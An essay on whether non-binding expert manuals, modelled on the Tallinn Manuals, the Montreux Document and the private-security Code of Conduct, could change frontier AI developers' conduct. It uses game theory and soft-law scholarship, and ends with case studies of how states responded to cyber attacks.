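# Whether Non-Binding Expert Manuals Can Change the Conduct of Frontier AI Developers

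## What expert manuals are and how three of them were made

An expert manual is a set of rules, with commentary, in which specialists describe what they believe the law or good practice in a field to be. The specialists don't represent governments, and the text is not binding. International lawyers have written such manuals on the conduct of war since at least 1880 and on cyber operations in the past fifteen years. Governments and companies have agreed on similar non-binding texts for the private security industry. Lawyers disagree about whether such texts change what states and companies do. The same question now arises for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A manual on their duties might improve their conduct, but it might also give companies and governments a reason to delay stronger measures.

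The question became pressing in September 2026, when the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, asked the UN Security Council for safeguards on the technology their companies build. Amodei wanted common standards for testing models and for dealing with misuse and loss of control (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). Altman asked for international standards and fast reporting of safety incidents (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). The second article also noted that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for a slower pace. The United States, where both companies are based, refused. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that worries about control did not justify new global governance, and President Trump had said a day earlier that the country "rejects"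 global regulation of AI. A treaty that binds these companies therefore looks unlikely for now, and non-binding texts are the obvious substitute.

Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argued that AI executives' warnings demand urgent international legal efforts. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, belongs to the Oxford Process, a group that has issued several statements on how international law applies to cyber operations, each signed by more than 100 experts. The group plans to take up AI. Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI* reports Koh's reasoning that official talks on cyber norms had stalled and that governments tend to accept norms that someone has firmly declared. "You can't beat something with nothing," Koh said. In support, he mentioned that the United Nations has since quoted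 the group's work, though this does not yet show that the work has changed conduct.

The UN Global Compact, a voluntary pledge with more than 12,000 participants, is a less hopeful precedent. Buzatu reports in *Towards an International Code of Conduct for Private Security Providers* that, according to critics, companies get good publicity from the pledge without showing that they comply, and use it to discourage states from making binding rules. It also matters who writes the standards. Cofone (2026) observed in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that AI providers, not regulators, increasingly set the standards for judging their own systems.

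### The basic terms

Soft law is any written standard that aims to guide conduct but is not legally binding in itself. *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance*, from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), gives two examples: the 2019 AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI.

A restatement is a text intended to set out the law as it already is (*lex lata*), rather than the law someone would like to see (*lex ferenda*). For example, a manual restates the law if it says that a state keeps its own obligations under international law when it hires armed guards from a private company, but makes a recommendation if it says that the state should not choose the company on price alone, since no international rule requires that. An accurate restatement has an authority that a recommendation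 lacks, because the law behind it already binds the reader, whatever the status of the document.

Much of that law does not come from treaties. Customary international law arises when states behave consistently (state practice) because they believe the law requires it (*opinio juris*). National courts do not try serving foreign presidents, and governments say this is because the law forbids it, so both elements are present. Governments also roll out a red carpet for visiting presidents, but however often they do so, it remains a courtesy because nobody thinks the law requires it.

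A black-letter rule is a short, numbered rule in a manual, which the authors then explain in a commentary. Rule 2 of the second Tallinn Manual, for instance, gives a state sovereign authority over the cyber infrastructure, people and cyber activities on its territory, subject to its international obligations.

### The Tallinn Manuals

In the spring of 2007, cyber attacks disrupted the websites of Estonia's government, banks and newspapers. Afterwards, a group of NATO members founded the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a research and training institute in Tallinn that NATO accredits but does not run. In 2009 the centre invited an independent group of experts to write a manual on the international law of cyber warfare. The group could model its work on the San Remo Manual of 1994 on war at sea, which many national militaries later drew on, and a Harvard manual of 2009 on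 air and missile warfare.

Michael Schmitt, a professor of international law, directed both Tallinn Manual projects and describes the process in *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*. For the 2013 manual, every member of the expert group researched and drafted rules, and small teams refined the drafts. The full group met in Tallinn eight times between 2010 and 2012, for three days each time. Outside reviewers commented before the group approved the final 95 rules, which covered only cyber operations that involve the use of force or take place in armed conflict.

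Most of what government lawyers deal with day to day falls below that level, so the centre started a second project on the law of peacetime. This time specialists in each topic wrote the first drafts, and a second group of experts revised them in three week-long sessions in 2015 and 2016. Tallinn Manual 2.0 appeared in 2017 with 154 rules and replaced the earlier book.

The experts in both groups acted in their personal capacity, including those who held government posts. Every expert had to agree to each black-letter rule. Observers from several organisations joined the discussions, but the group did not need their consent. The experts agreed that each rule, as worded, reflects customary international law, unless it expressly refers to a treaty. They did not offer the rules as best practice or as proposals for reform. The manual itself is not binding, but to the extent that the experts are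 right, its rules bind every state, except possibly one that has persistently objected to the custom in question.

Schmitt concedes that states classify most of their cyber practice and seldom say publicly what they think the law requires, which makes it hard to identify any custom specific to cyber operations. The experts took general rules that states already accept, such as sovereignty, and worked out how they apply to computers. This method is reasonable, but it relies more on the experts' judgment than the word "restatement" suggests.

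The rules also had to be broad enough for every expert to accept. Just Security's *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law of Cyber Operations*, an explainer from the week of publication, called Rule 2 "hardly a normative epiphany". Disagreements went into the commentary, where the wording indicates how much support each view had: an even split, a majority and a minority, "a few" (one or two experts), or a position that the experts merely "acknowledged", usually because a state held it and none of them did.

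One such dispute concerned Estonia's plan to keep backup copies of critical government data in other countries. The majority thought that an attacker who disrupted the Estonian government's work by interfering with these copies would violate Estonia's sovereignty, wherever the servers were. A few experts thought a violation requires some effect on a state's own territory or on a platform with sovereign status. The manual includes both views, so a government lawyer can cite either.

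States avoided close involvement in the first manual. For the second, the Dutch foreign ministry invited them to comment on drafts at three two-day meetings in The Hague, unofficially and without attribution. Delegations from more than 50 states and international organisations attended, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The experts did not have to accept the comments, but they sometimes did. Just Security reports that the group rewrote an important part of one chapter after a US State Department representative spotted a basic error. The meetings gave governments early knowledge of the text and some influence over it, but they did not amount to endorsement, as Schmitt warns readers.

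### The Montreux Document

The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan brought very large numbers of private guards into conflict zones. After reports of violence against civilians for which nobody seemed to be held accountable, commentators claimed that the security companies worked in a "legal vacuum". In 2006, the Swiss government and the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation with a special role under the Geneva Conventions, set out to show that this was wrong.

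They did so through officials from 17 states, who negotiated the text in a series of meetings and adopted it by consensus in the Swiss town of Montreux on 17 September 2008. The states included China, the United States, the United Kingdom, and Iraq and Afghanistan, where many of the guards worked. Industry representatives, academics and civil society groups gave advice.

ICRC's *The Montreux Document* (2009) reprints the two-part text with explanatory comments. Part One contains 27 statements of existing legal obligations and sorts most of them by a state's relation to the company. The contracting state hires the company, the territorial state is where it operates, and the home state is where it is registered or has its main management. A contracting state, for example, may not give a company the powers of the officer responsible for a prisoner-of-war camp, because the Geneva Conventions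 assign that job to the state.

Part Two lists 73 good practices for states, including looking into a company's past conduct before hiring it, writing respect for humanitarian law into the contract, and providing for penalties such as fines or exclusion from future work. No state has a legal duty to adopt any of them, and the drafters accepted that some states would lack the means to adopt them all.

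The division between the two parts is not strict. Part One includes a statement that company directors and managers may be liable for international crimes by staff under their effective control. Buzatu thinks this arguably went beyond customary law at the time. If so, 17 governments agreed to a statement that went slightly beyond existing law, in a document that disclaims any new obligations.

States support the document by sending a letter to the Swiss foreign ministry, without signing or ratifying it. It now has the support of 61 states and three international organisations, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *The Montreux Document*. Companies cannot join. Participants have had a forum for exchanging experience since December 2014, but it has no mandate to inspect anyone.

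### The International Code of Conduct

Industry representatives at the last Montreux meeting welcomed the document but said its weakness was that it relied on states to put it into effect, and the companies often worked where the state barely functioned. They asked Switzerland to help them develop regulation "with teeth" that would apply to the companies themselves.

Buzatu, who led the drafting support at a Geneva research centre and admits to an insider's partiality, gives two reasons why the industry asked for the Code. In September 2007 guards from the US company Blackwater killed civilians in Nisour Square in Baghdad, and the troubled investigation that followed damaged the whole sector's reputation. Companies also wanted one international standard to streamline their operations. A UN working group on mercenaries had drafted a binding convention, but the United States and the United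 Kingdom strongly opposed it and it made no progress after 2008, so the Code did not displace a treaty that was close to adoption.

Work on the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers began in January 2009. At a workshop that March, private security companies insisted that the standard should apply wherever they operated, in war or not, so participants favoured human rights standards over the law of armed conflict as its main basis. Governments and civil society groups joined the negotiations. Fifty-eight companies signed the code in November 2010, and by September 2013 it had 708 signatories (Clapham, Jerbi and colleagues, 2013, *The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers*).

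The current version of ICoCA's *International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers* (2024) requires companies to forbid their staff from using firearms against people except in self-defence, in defence of others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life. Companies must also make compliance with the Code part of their contracts with staff and subcontractors. The Code itself creates no legal obligations, but a contract clause that repeats it may well create them.

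The founding companies also promised to set up independent oversight within 18 months, but it took almost three years. Van Amstel and Rodenhäuser (2016), in *The Montreux Document and the International Code of Conduct*, date the agreement on the oversight body's statutes to February 2013, and the International Code of Conduct Association opened in Geneva that September. Hundreds of companies signed the code before any outside body could check on them. Governments, companies and civil society organisations each hold four of the association's twelve board seats. Its tasks are to certify member companies, monitor their conduct and handle complaints.

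### How the three texts differ

| | Tallinn Manuals (2013, 2017) | Montreux Document (2008) | International Code of Conduct (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Independent experts in a personal capacity | 17 governments, with Switzerland and the Red Cross as conveners | Companies, governments and civil society groups, with Swiss support |
| Addressee | States, through their legal advisers | States | Private security companies |
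| Claim | Existing law | Existing law (Part One) and good practice (Part Two) | Good practice, from human rights and humanitarian law |
| Endorsement | None; states commented unofficially on the second manual | 61 states and three international organisations | 58 companies at signing, 708 by September 2013 |
| Oversight | None | None; a forum for exchange since 2014 | An association since 2013 |

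Of the three, only the Tallinn Manuals are purely expert texts. Governments negotiated the Montreux Document, so some of the states that support it helped write it. The Code is the only one that addresses companies directly. The Montreux Document recalls some duties of security companies and their staff, but it is addressed to states, and the companies' duties in it come largely from national law.

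A manual for frontier AI developers written by independent specialists would have the same kind of authors as the Tallinn Manuals and, like the Code, would be addressed to companies. None of the three texts combined the two. It would also have less existing international law to restate, since international human rights law binds only states, as the comments in the ICRC edition of Montreux point out. The drafters would have to work from national law and from states' duties to regulate companies, or else recommend good practice without claiming that the law already requires it.

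## How a non-binding text could change conduct or excuse inaction

An expert manual is not binding, so it can change companies' conduct only if something else gives them a reason to follow it. Companies may adopt its wording because they expect others to, and their lawyers may rely on it when advising management. Customers and investors may punish companies that fall short of it, or someone with power over the companies may make it binding. A manual could also do harm if it persuades people that a law is no longer necessary.

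Much of the theory in this area addresses the narrower question of why governments write soft law when they could sign a treaty. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal gave an influential answer in 2000, which *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) summarises. Legal arrangements are harder or softer depending on how precise the rules are, how far they bind, and whether a third party such as a court has authority to interpret and apply them. Governments accept something softer when a hard agreement would be too difficult to reach, for instance because many parties are involved or the facts are uncertain. By these measures Tallinn Manual 2.0 is soft, even if some of its rules are precise.

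Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, propose four explanations for why states use soft law. It can solve a coordination problem, limit the damage when a state breaks a commitment, let a leading state revise an outdated rule easily, or supply a non-binding interpretation of a binding rule. Only the coordination and interpretation explanations apply easily to a text written by private experts, because the other two assume that states have made promises to one another. Guzman and Meyer agree with the common view that soft law affects behaviour less than hard law, other things being equal. They add that other things often aren't equal, because a state may accept more demanding terms if they are non-binding.

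### Coordination on a shared reading

In a coordination game, each player wants to do whatever the others do. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, have agreed to warn each other about serious safety incidents but haven't settled what counts as one. A broad reading covers any case in which a model gets out of its test environment, while a narrow reading requires that the model also damaged someone else's system. Neither company cares which reading they adopt, but if they use different ones, their warnings are not comparable and the scheme is useless. In the table, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

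| | B uses broad reading | B uses narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| A uses broad reading | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A uses narrow reading | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The game has two stable outcomes, in which neither company gains by switching alone. If both choose at random, they choose the same reading only half the time. A does better with the broad reading if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to use it. A manual that recommends the broad reading can by itself raise A's estimate above 50%, if each company knows that the other has seen it. Neither company has to believe that the experts are right.

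The legal scholar Richard McAdams built a theory of law on this idea. In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (2000), he argued that a government could get people to drive on the left just by announcing it, even if everybody knew it would never punish anyone for driving on the right. The announcement makes one solution (a "focal point") stand out, so drivers expect each other to choose it. In one experiment he cites, two players had to match each other's choice among three options, and a suggestion from the experimenters raised the success rate from 40% to 98%. In another, a randomly chosen member of a group of four told the rest what he might choose, and coordination rose from 17.8% to 78.9%. McAdams admits that these experiments support his theory only indirectly, because they did not involve law.

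A message can create a focal point only if each player knows about it and has reason to think that the others do too. It also has to stand out from competing messages. McAdams imagines a society choosing between three systems of measurement, each with many supporters. One more endorsement changes nothing unless its source is special in some way. He thinks that law usually has the advantage here, partly because people look up rules that might carry a penalty. But if several local governments backed different systems and only one religious leader spoke up, the leader's choice might win. A group of experts could have a similar advantage when governments disagree or say nothing. It would lose that advantage if rival groups published their own manuals, or on any question where its own members split, as the Tallinn experts did over backup data stored abroad, because readers can't tell from a text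 that presents two readings which one others will follow.

Usually the players care which reading they settle on. Suppose B has more escapes to report and so prefers the narrow reading. If both companies use the broad one, A gets 3 and B gets 2; if both use the narrow one, A gets 2 and B gets 3. B then uses the broad reading only if it thinks A is more than 60% likely to use it. The manual can still work, but it has to shift expectations further. *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (McAdams and Nadler, 2003) reports an experiment on a game with sharper conflict, in which each player wants to be aggressive while the other backs down. Messages that highlighted one outcome tended to produce it, even when a random mechanical process had picked the message. A human speaker had significantly more influence than the random device only when the experimenters had chosen the speaker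 on merit, which is mildly encouraging for expert groups. But *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) found that even tiny differences in payoff can cause large coordination failures.

Guzman and Meyer give the International Olympic Committee as a real-world example. Governments do not control this private body, and many of them compete to host the Games. Once it has picked a city, nobody stages a rival event, because neither the host nor the losing bidders have a reason to defect.

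The situation is different when each company gains by abandoning a practice the others follow. Suppose the two developers must each decide whether to delay a new model for two months of safety tests. If only one tests, the other takes its customers.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A skips | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B tests, A gets 4 by skipping and 3 by testing. If B skips, A gets 1 by skipping and 0 by testing. Both companies do better by skipping whatever the other does, so each gets 1 although both would prefer 3. A manual that recommends testing might convince A that B will test, but A would still skip. McAdams likewise argues that the right expectations are enough to solve a coordination problem, but that solving a cooperation problem requires changing the payoffs. Here, the payoff from skipping would have to fall by more than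 1. With a penalty of 2, for example, a company that skips gets 2 if the other tests and −1 if it doesn't, so testing is better in both cases.

Outsiders may find it hard to tell which game companies are playing. Suppose both developers fear an accident so much that testing together is worth 5 to each, while the other payoffs stay the same. Each would then rather test if the other does, and a manual could help by assuring each that the other will test. Executives who ask for common standards may be in this position. Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within a week of calling for a slower pace, but this is consistent with both games, since in either one a company that expects its rival to skip testing will skip it too. Guzman and Meyer note that governments face the same uncertainty about each other's payoffs and sometimes prefer a treaty for that reason.

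A single manual would probably contain rules of both kinds. *International "Standards" and International Governance* (Abbott, 2000) likewise distinguishes between two purposes of standards, coordinating behaviour and limiting it. Rules on definitions, reporting formats and contact points mostly serve to coordinate. Delaying a release or publishing embarrassing test results puts a company at a disadvantage to competitors that may not do the same, so a manual needs one of the other routes to get companies to follow rules like these.

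### Use by in-house lawyers

Binding law is often vague. It may require an AI developer to take reasonable care, for instance, without specifying which tests that involves. The company's lawyers still have to decide, often at short notice, and a manual gives them an answer with reasons. If a lawyer expects a judge, a regulator or opposing counsel to consult the same manual, departing from it becomes a risk she has to explain to management. Once she has written the manual's rule into an internal procedure, engineers may follow it without having heard of the manual.

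The theory supports the idea that a non-binding text can influence how a binding rule is interpreted. Guzman and Meyer use the term "international common law" for non-binding interpretations by international courts and organisations. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the International Court of Justice held that a state may use force to defend an ally only after an armed attack on that ally, not after a lesser use of force. The judgment formally bound only Nicaragua and the United States, and only in that dispute, but lawyers still refer to it when they discuss collective self-defence. Similarly, American courts consult congressional committee reports when they interpret statutes, although the reports are not law.

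An expert group has a weaker claim to attention than a court, because no government asked it to interpret anything. Its influence would have to come from the quality of its work and the lack of a better source. The manual also needs a binding duty to interpret, and AI developers currently have few under international law. Where national law imposes one, the manual may still supply useful information. McAdams has since argued that law changes behaviour by signalling information as well as by helping people coordinate, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?*. A manual that sets out which dangers specialists take seriously could do the same.

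When a developer's management has already decided to release a model, its lawyers will look for a reading of the manual that allows the release. A manual that records minority views makes such a reading easier to find. Citing a manual in a legal memo therefore proves that someone used the text, but not that it affected the decision.

### Reputation

When a state breaks its word, others trust its promises less and offer less in return for them. According to Guzman and Meyer, this is one of three consequences that make international law work, along with retaliation and reciprocity, in which the other side stops complying too. A treaty is the most solemn promise a state can make, so breaking one damages its reputation more than breaking a soft-law commitment does. Governments may prefer the smaller damage, since a state's loss of reputation benefits nobody else.

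This account assumes that someone made a promise. The companies that signed the International Code of Conduct did, but no state promised anything when the Tallinn Manuals came out. Concern for reputation would lead developers to follow an AI manual mainly if they had publicly endorsed it. Critics could also hold a company to a standard it had never accepted, but the company could answer that it disagrees with the experts, which is less embarrassing than admitting to a broken promise.

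Outsiders must also be able to detect a violation. In the testing game, a company gains 1 by skipping a test. If outsiders discover only one skipped test in four, the reputational damage from each discovery must exceed 4 to outweigh that gain. Guzman and Meyer describe reputational penalties between states as limited and unpredictable, partly because third parties often can't observe what happened and there is no neutral judge to establish it. The same difficulty arises with tests inside a company, and it gets worse if the rule is vague, since nobody can show that a company has failed to test "adequately".

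A powerful participant may change a standard by openly breaking it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 45 members set non-binding guidelines on nuclear exports, had long ruled out civilian nuclear trade with India. In 2005 and 2006 the United States negotiated a deal with India that permitted such trade, without going to the group first. Several members objected, but the group agreed to allow the trade in September 2008. Guzman and Meyer see this as a possible advantage of soft law, because outdated rules can change without unanimous renegotiation. The same flexibility would weaken a safety manual if a leading developer dropped an expensive rule and its competitors did the same instead of criticising it.

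### Incorporation

Incorporation means adopting a soft-law text in a statute, contract, licence, court ruling or certification scheme that has consequences. Meyer (2009), in *Soft Law as Delegation*, defines soft law as non-binding instruments that acquire legal effect through domestic law or binding international agreements. Abbott and Snidal were more cautious. In a remark quoted by Shaffer and Pollack, they said that soft law is sometimes "a way station to harder legalization" but is often preferable on its own terms.

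A non-binding manual might begin to change conduct when an official has to write safety conditions into a government contract for AI services. Drafting them from scratch takes time and technical knowledge that the office may lack, so she copies the relevant rules from the manual or requires compliance with them. A developer that violates them can then lose the contract or owe damages. This changes the developer's payoffs without changing the wording of the rules, and it can solve a prisoner's dilemma if the contract is valuable enough and somebody checks compliance. The contract affects only the companies that want it, whereas a statute could cover all of them.

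An official who wants to copy from a manual needs rules that state who must do what, and will find little to use in a commentary that sets out majority and minority views. Drafters who want governments to adopt their rules should probably write them differently from drafters who want to describe the law. However, Shaffer and Pollack argue that when soft law becomes linked to binding regimes, the parties bargain more strategically and the text loses some of the informality that made agreement easy. Companies that expect a manual to end up in their contracts have good reason to lobby its drafters.

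### Good substitutes for law and cover for inaction

So far, soft law has appeared as an aid to binding law or as a second-best option. Shaffer and Pollack argue that earlier scholars overlooked a third use, in which states and other actors promote soft law to undermine binding law they dislike. They expect this mostly when powerful states disagree about who should bear the costs, as in the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food. Companies may have a similar motive before any law exists.

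*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how companies can prevent a law by improving their conduct voluntarily. Consumers who want a law have to organise and lobby for it, which takes money and effort. If companies improve enough beforehand, the law would add too little to justify lobbying, so consumers don't pursue it. Under certain conditions, this leaves some people better off and nobody worse off, once the costs of influencing policy are counted. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also found that companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals when conservation groups gained members, which they took as a sign of a greater threat of regulation.

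Voluntary action that prevents a law is not necessarily bad. In a simplified example, a law would bring benefits of 10 and political downsides of 6, and it passes if people think the benefits it would add outweigh the downsides.

| | No voluntary action | Voluntary action yields 5 | Voluntary action seems to yield 5 but yields 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law seems to add | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Political cost | 6 | 6 | 6 |
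| Does the law pass? | Yes | No | No |
| Net gain to society | 4 | 5 | 1 |

When companies actually deliver 5, voluntary action is a good substitute for the law. Society is better off than it would have been with the law, because it gets half the benefits and avoids the political fight. When companies only appear to deliver 5, the law fails for the same reason, but society gets 1 instead of 4. Voluntary action is then cover for inaction, because it reduces pressure for stronger measures without improving conduct enough to replace them.

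In this example, voluntary action stops the law whenever it seems to yield more than 4. If it really does yield more than 4, society is better off without the law, so harm arises only when voluntary action yields less than it seems to. But this result depends on legislators looking far enough ahead. If they don't, even sincere voluntary efforts can give them a reason not to act. Suppose that the law costs 6 once but brings 10 in each of two years, a net gain of 14, while companies sincerely deliver 5 a year without it. Over the two years, the law would bring 10 more than voluntary action, which exceeds its cost of 6. A legislature that considers only the first year sees a gain of 5, which is less than the cost, and drops the bill. Society then ends up with 10 instead of 14, and possibly less, because companies may reduce their efforts once the bill is dropped.

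A manual affects this calculation mostly through appearances. A company's endorsement is public, but few people can see whether it runs the tests. Endorsement could therefore make voluntary action look more effective without making it so. The manual could also narrow this gap between appearance and effect if its rules are specific enough, and auditors or journalists have enough access, to show that a company has broken them.

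Voluntary action can also prevent a law only if that law would otherwise pass. If the political cost were 12 instead of 6, the law would fail with or without voluntary action, and even a yield of 1 would be better than nothing. The International Code of Conduct seems to have been in this position, and a manual on frontier AI would be in the same position with respect to a treaty. National laws may be easier to pass, so the danger that voluntary action will excuse inaction is greater there. Experiments can help to show whether voters and officials lose interest in a law when companies act voluntarily.

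### What an observer would see

Companies might behave as a manual recommends even if the manual did not influence them. Shaffer and Pollack quote the legal scholar Kal Raustiala's distinction between compliance, where conduct matches a rule, whatever the reason, and effectiveness, where the rule caused the conduct. Establishing effectiveness requires an estimate of what would have happened without the text.

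McAdams and Nadler's *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* calls the focal point theory "exceedingly difficult" to test in the field, even for ordinary law. Drivers, for example, may also obey traffic laws because they fear a fine or respect the authorities. An expert manual carries no penalties of its own, so fear of punishment doesn't complicate the test until someone incorporates the manual into binding rules. Gulati's review of McAdams's later book suggests comparing places, since similar stop signs work better in some countries than in others. One could likewise compare companies that face the same manual under different laws, or compare the rules in one manual that cost little to follow with those that cost a lot.

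Arbitrary details are especially useful for detecting a manual's influence. If a manual sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and companies that previously used different deadlines switch to 72 hours, the manual is the likely reason. It is weaker evidence if they all test for an obvious danger, because they might have done so anyway. Each mechanism would produce a different pattern, and an observer would have to rule out a rival explanation for each.

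| Mechanism | What an observer would see | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Companies switch to the manual's definitions and formats soon after publication, but not to rules that are expensive to follow alone | They copied a market leader or a large customer |
| In-house lawyers | Legal advice relies on the manual and changes planned decisions, mostly where a binding duty is vague | Lawyers cited it for decisions that management had already made |
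| Reputation | Companies that endorsed the text improve most on rules that outsiders can check, and exposed violations cost them business | Companies that already behaved well were the first to sign |
| Incorporation | Statutes, contracts or licences use the text, and conduct then changes among the companies they cover | Officials would have written similar requirements anyway |
| Good substitute for law | Support for a law falls, while conduct improves substantially and stays better after the threat of a law has passed | New technology or customer demand improved conduct |
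| Cover for inaction | Opponents of a viable law point to the text, the law stalls, and conduct hardly changes | The law lacked the votes in any case |

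## Case studies: how states acted in cyber incidents after the Tallinn Manual

Governments' reactions to real cyber attacks are one way to test whether the Tallinn Manuals influence states. If governments treat the rules as law, the victim of an attack would likely accuse the attacker of breaking one of them. Efrony and Shany (2018) examined eleven incidents in *A Rule Book on the Shelf* and found a gap between the rules and how states responded.

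Dan Efrony was once the Israeli military's chief lawyer, and Yuval Shany teaches international law at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In a June 2018 draft, they set out to evaluate how far international law, as the Manuals reflect it, influences what states do. The version that the American Journal of International Law published that October aims more narrowly to evaluate whether states accept the Tallinn rules. This aim suits the evidence better, because public statements usually contain some evidence of acceptance but often none of influence.

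### How Efrony and Shany measured acceptance

All eleven incidents happened after the first Manual appeared in 2013. The sample includes only attacks that had become public, so it favours dramatic ones with a suspect somebody was willing to name.

Efrony and Shany checked whether governments referred to their rights and duties under international law as the Manual describes them, and compared what states did with what the rules allow. They then considered whether states accept the rules, reject them or are waiting to see.

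These checks can conflict. A government that expels the attacker's diplomats complies with the rules, but it might have done the same without knowing them. A government that never mentions international law may still agree with the Manual. The Cipher Brief's *A Reference for Cyber Operations* quotes Rule 32, under which peacetime cyber espionage is not illegal in itself, although the methods used may be. A state that complains about stolen files without calling the theft unlawful therefore takes the same position as the experts. A state's silence about the law counts against a rule only if the rule clearly prohibits what the attacker did.

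### Sony Pictures, 2014

On 24 November 2014, employees of the film studio Sony Pictures found that their computers no longer worked. Hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace had copied large amounts of company data, including unreleased films and executives' emails, and then wiped much of the network. They leaked the material over the following weeks and demanded that Sony withdraw *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader. In December they threatened violence against cinemas that showed it. Sony cancelled the planned release, but later released the film online and in some independent cinemas.

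A lawyer applying the Manual would probably first conclude that the United States could not have responded with military force in self-defence. Under Rule 69, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional operation that counts as one. Wiping a studio's computers without injuring anyone almost certainly falls short of that.

Sovereignty is a more promising basis for a complaint. Rule 4 forbids cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. Most of the experts thought that causing physical damage from abroad violates sovereignty, and they were willing to treat some losses of functionality the same way, such as those that require replacing parts of a machine. They could not agree on whether an operation that merely deletes data violates it. The Sony attack was a borderline case, and a government lawyer could reasonably have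 argued that North Korea had broken the rule.

If it had, the United States could have taken countermeasures. These are normally unlawful acts, such as disabling another government's servers, that a victim may take in proportion to the injury to make the wrongdoer stop or make amends.

The US government blamed North Korea on 19 December. The FBI said that such intimidation fell "outside the bounds of acceptable state behavior", and Secretary of State John Kerry accused the country of disregarding international norms. President Obama promised to respond proportionally. Two days later he called the attack "cyber vandalism" rather than an act of war. None of them named a rule of international law that North Korea had broken. International law requires countermeasures to be proportionate, but Obama didn't say whether he was using the word in its legal or everyday sense.

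In late December 2014 North Korea's internet connection failed for several hours. The North Korean government blamed the United States, which did not say whether it was responsible. In January 2015 the United States imposed sanctions on three North Korean organisations and ten individuals. In 2018 American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer under US criminal law.

The sanctions help explain the missing legal language. A state may generally refuse to do business with foreigners, or send their diplomats home, without showing that anyone has broken the law. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion. A countermeasure is lawful only if the other state broke the law first, so a government that openly takes one has to identify the breach. The United States chose sanctions, so it did not have to decide whether North Korea had violated US sovereignty.

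### The Democratic National Committee, 2016

Russian intelligence services broke into the computers of the Democratic National Committee, the governing body of the US Democratic Party, in 2015 and 2016. Three days before the party's convention in July 2016, the website WikiLeaks published almost 20,000 of the committee's emails. Some showed officials disparaging Bernie Sanders, who had run against Hillary Clinton for the nomination, and the committee's chair resigned.

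Under the Manual, the theft alone was espionage, which Rule 32 does not prohibit, though the experts were divided over whether remote espionage becomes unlawful when its consequences are severe enough. The relevant rule for the leak is Rule 66, which prohibits intervention in another state's affairs. Intervention has to concern something that a state may decide freely, which an election clearly is, and it has to be coercive. Coercion is harder to establish, because publishing genuine emails may influence voters but doesn't force them to do anything. Altering the vote count would have been a much clearer case of coercion.

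A lawyer could also argue that Russia had violated US sovereignty by interfering with the running of an election, which is a government function. However, the committee is a private organisation, and its mail server plays no part in casting or counting votes.

On 7 October 2016 the US intelligence community and the Department of Homeland Security announced that the Russian government had directed the hacking in order to interfere with the election. They did not mention international law. In November the State Department's legal adviser said in a general speech that a cyber operation that interfered with another country's ability to hold an election would violate the rule against intervention, but he did not accuse Russia of breaking it.

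On 29 December, Obama responded by expelling 35 Russian officials, closing two Russian-owned properties and imposing sanctions on targets including Russia's military intelligence agency and its domestic security service. He justified these measures as a response to violations of "established international norms of behavior". Norms can include law, but American officials also used the word for voluntary standards, so the phrase committed the government to very little. He said the United States would take further measures, some of them in secret. Prosecutors charged twelve Russian military intelligence officers in July 2018.

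Only some of these rules had been published when American officials responded to the Sony attack and the election hacking. The rule numbers given here are those of Tallinn Manual 2.0, which appeared in February 2017, after Obama had left office. The 2013 Manual already had rules on sovereignty and countermeasures, and it defined a use of force by the same test of scale and effects, so lawyers working on the Sony attack could have consulted it. Whether they did is not public. The rules on intervention and peacetime espionage, which matter most for the election hacking, were new in the 2017 edition, though State Department lawyers had seen drafts at the meetings in The Hague. Both cases show how a government talked about rules that the experts considered existing law, but they cannot show whether publishing those rules changed anything.

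### Why governments said so little

After reviewing all eleven incidents, Efrony and Shany found it unclear whether states are ready to accept the Tallinn rules, and found states' interest in legal certainty uneven. They were more hopeful that the growing need for coordinated responses to cyber attacks may lead states to view the rules more favourably. The theory of coordination gives a reason to expect this, since allies who want to condemn an attack together need a common description of what was wrong with it, and they can cite a numbered rule with a commentary instead of negotiating one.

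Tsagourias (2019), in *The Slow Process of Normativizing Cyberspace*, summarises what Efrony and Shany observed: states treat international law as optional in cyber operations, act on legal and non-legal tracks in parallel, and vary how strictly they enforce the law. The American response to the election hacking fits this description, since it combined criminal charges and public sanctions with secret measures. Behaving this way leaves a government free to decide case by case. If it calls one attack illegal, others will expect it to say the same about the next one and to refrain from similar operations itself.

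Accusing another state of breaking international law can be awkward. In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken the records of more than 21 million people from the federal Office of Personnel Management. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said that one had to "salute" the Chinese for it and that the United States would not hesitate to do the same. Calling the theft illegal would have condemned something that Clapper's own agencies did. Governments may also fear that proving an accusation would reveal how they found the culprit.

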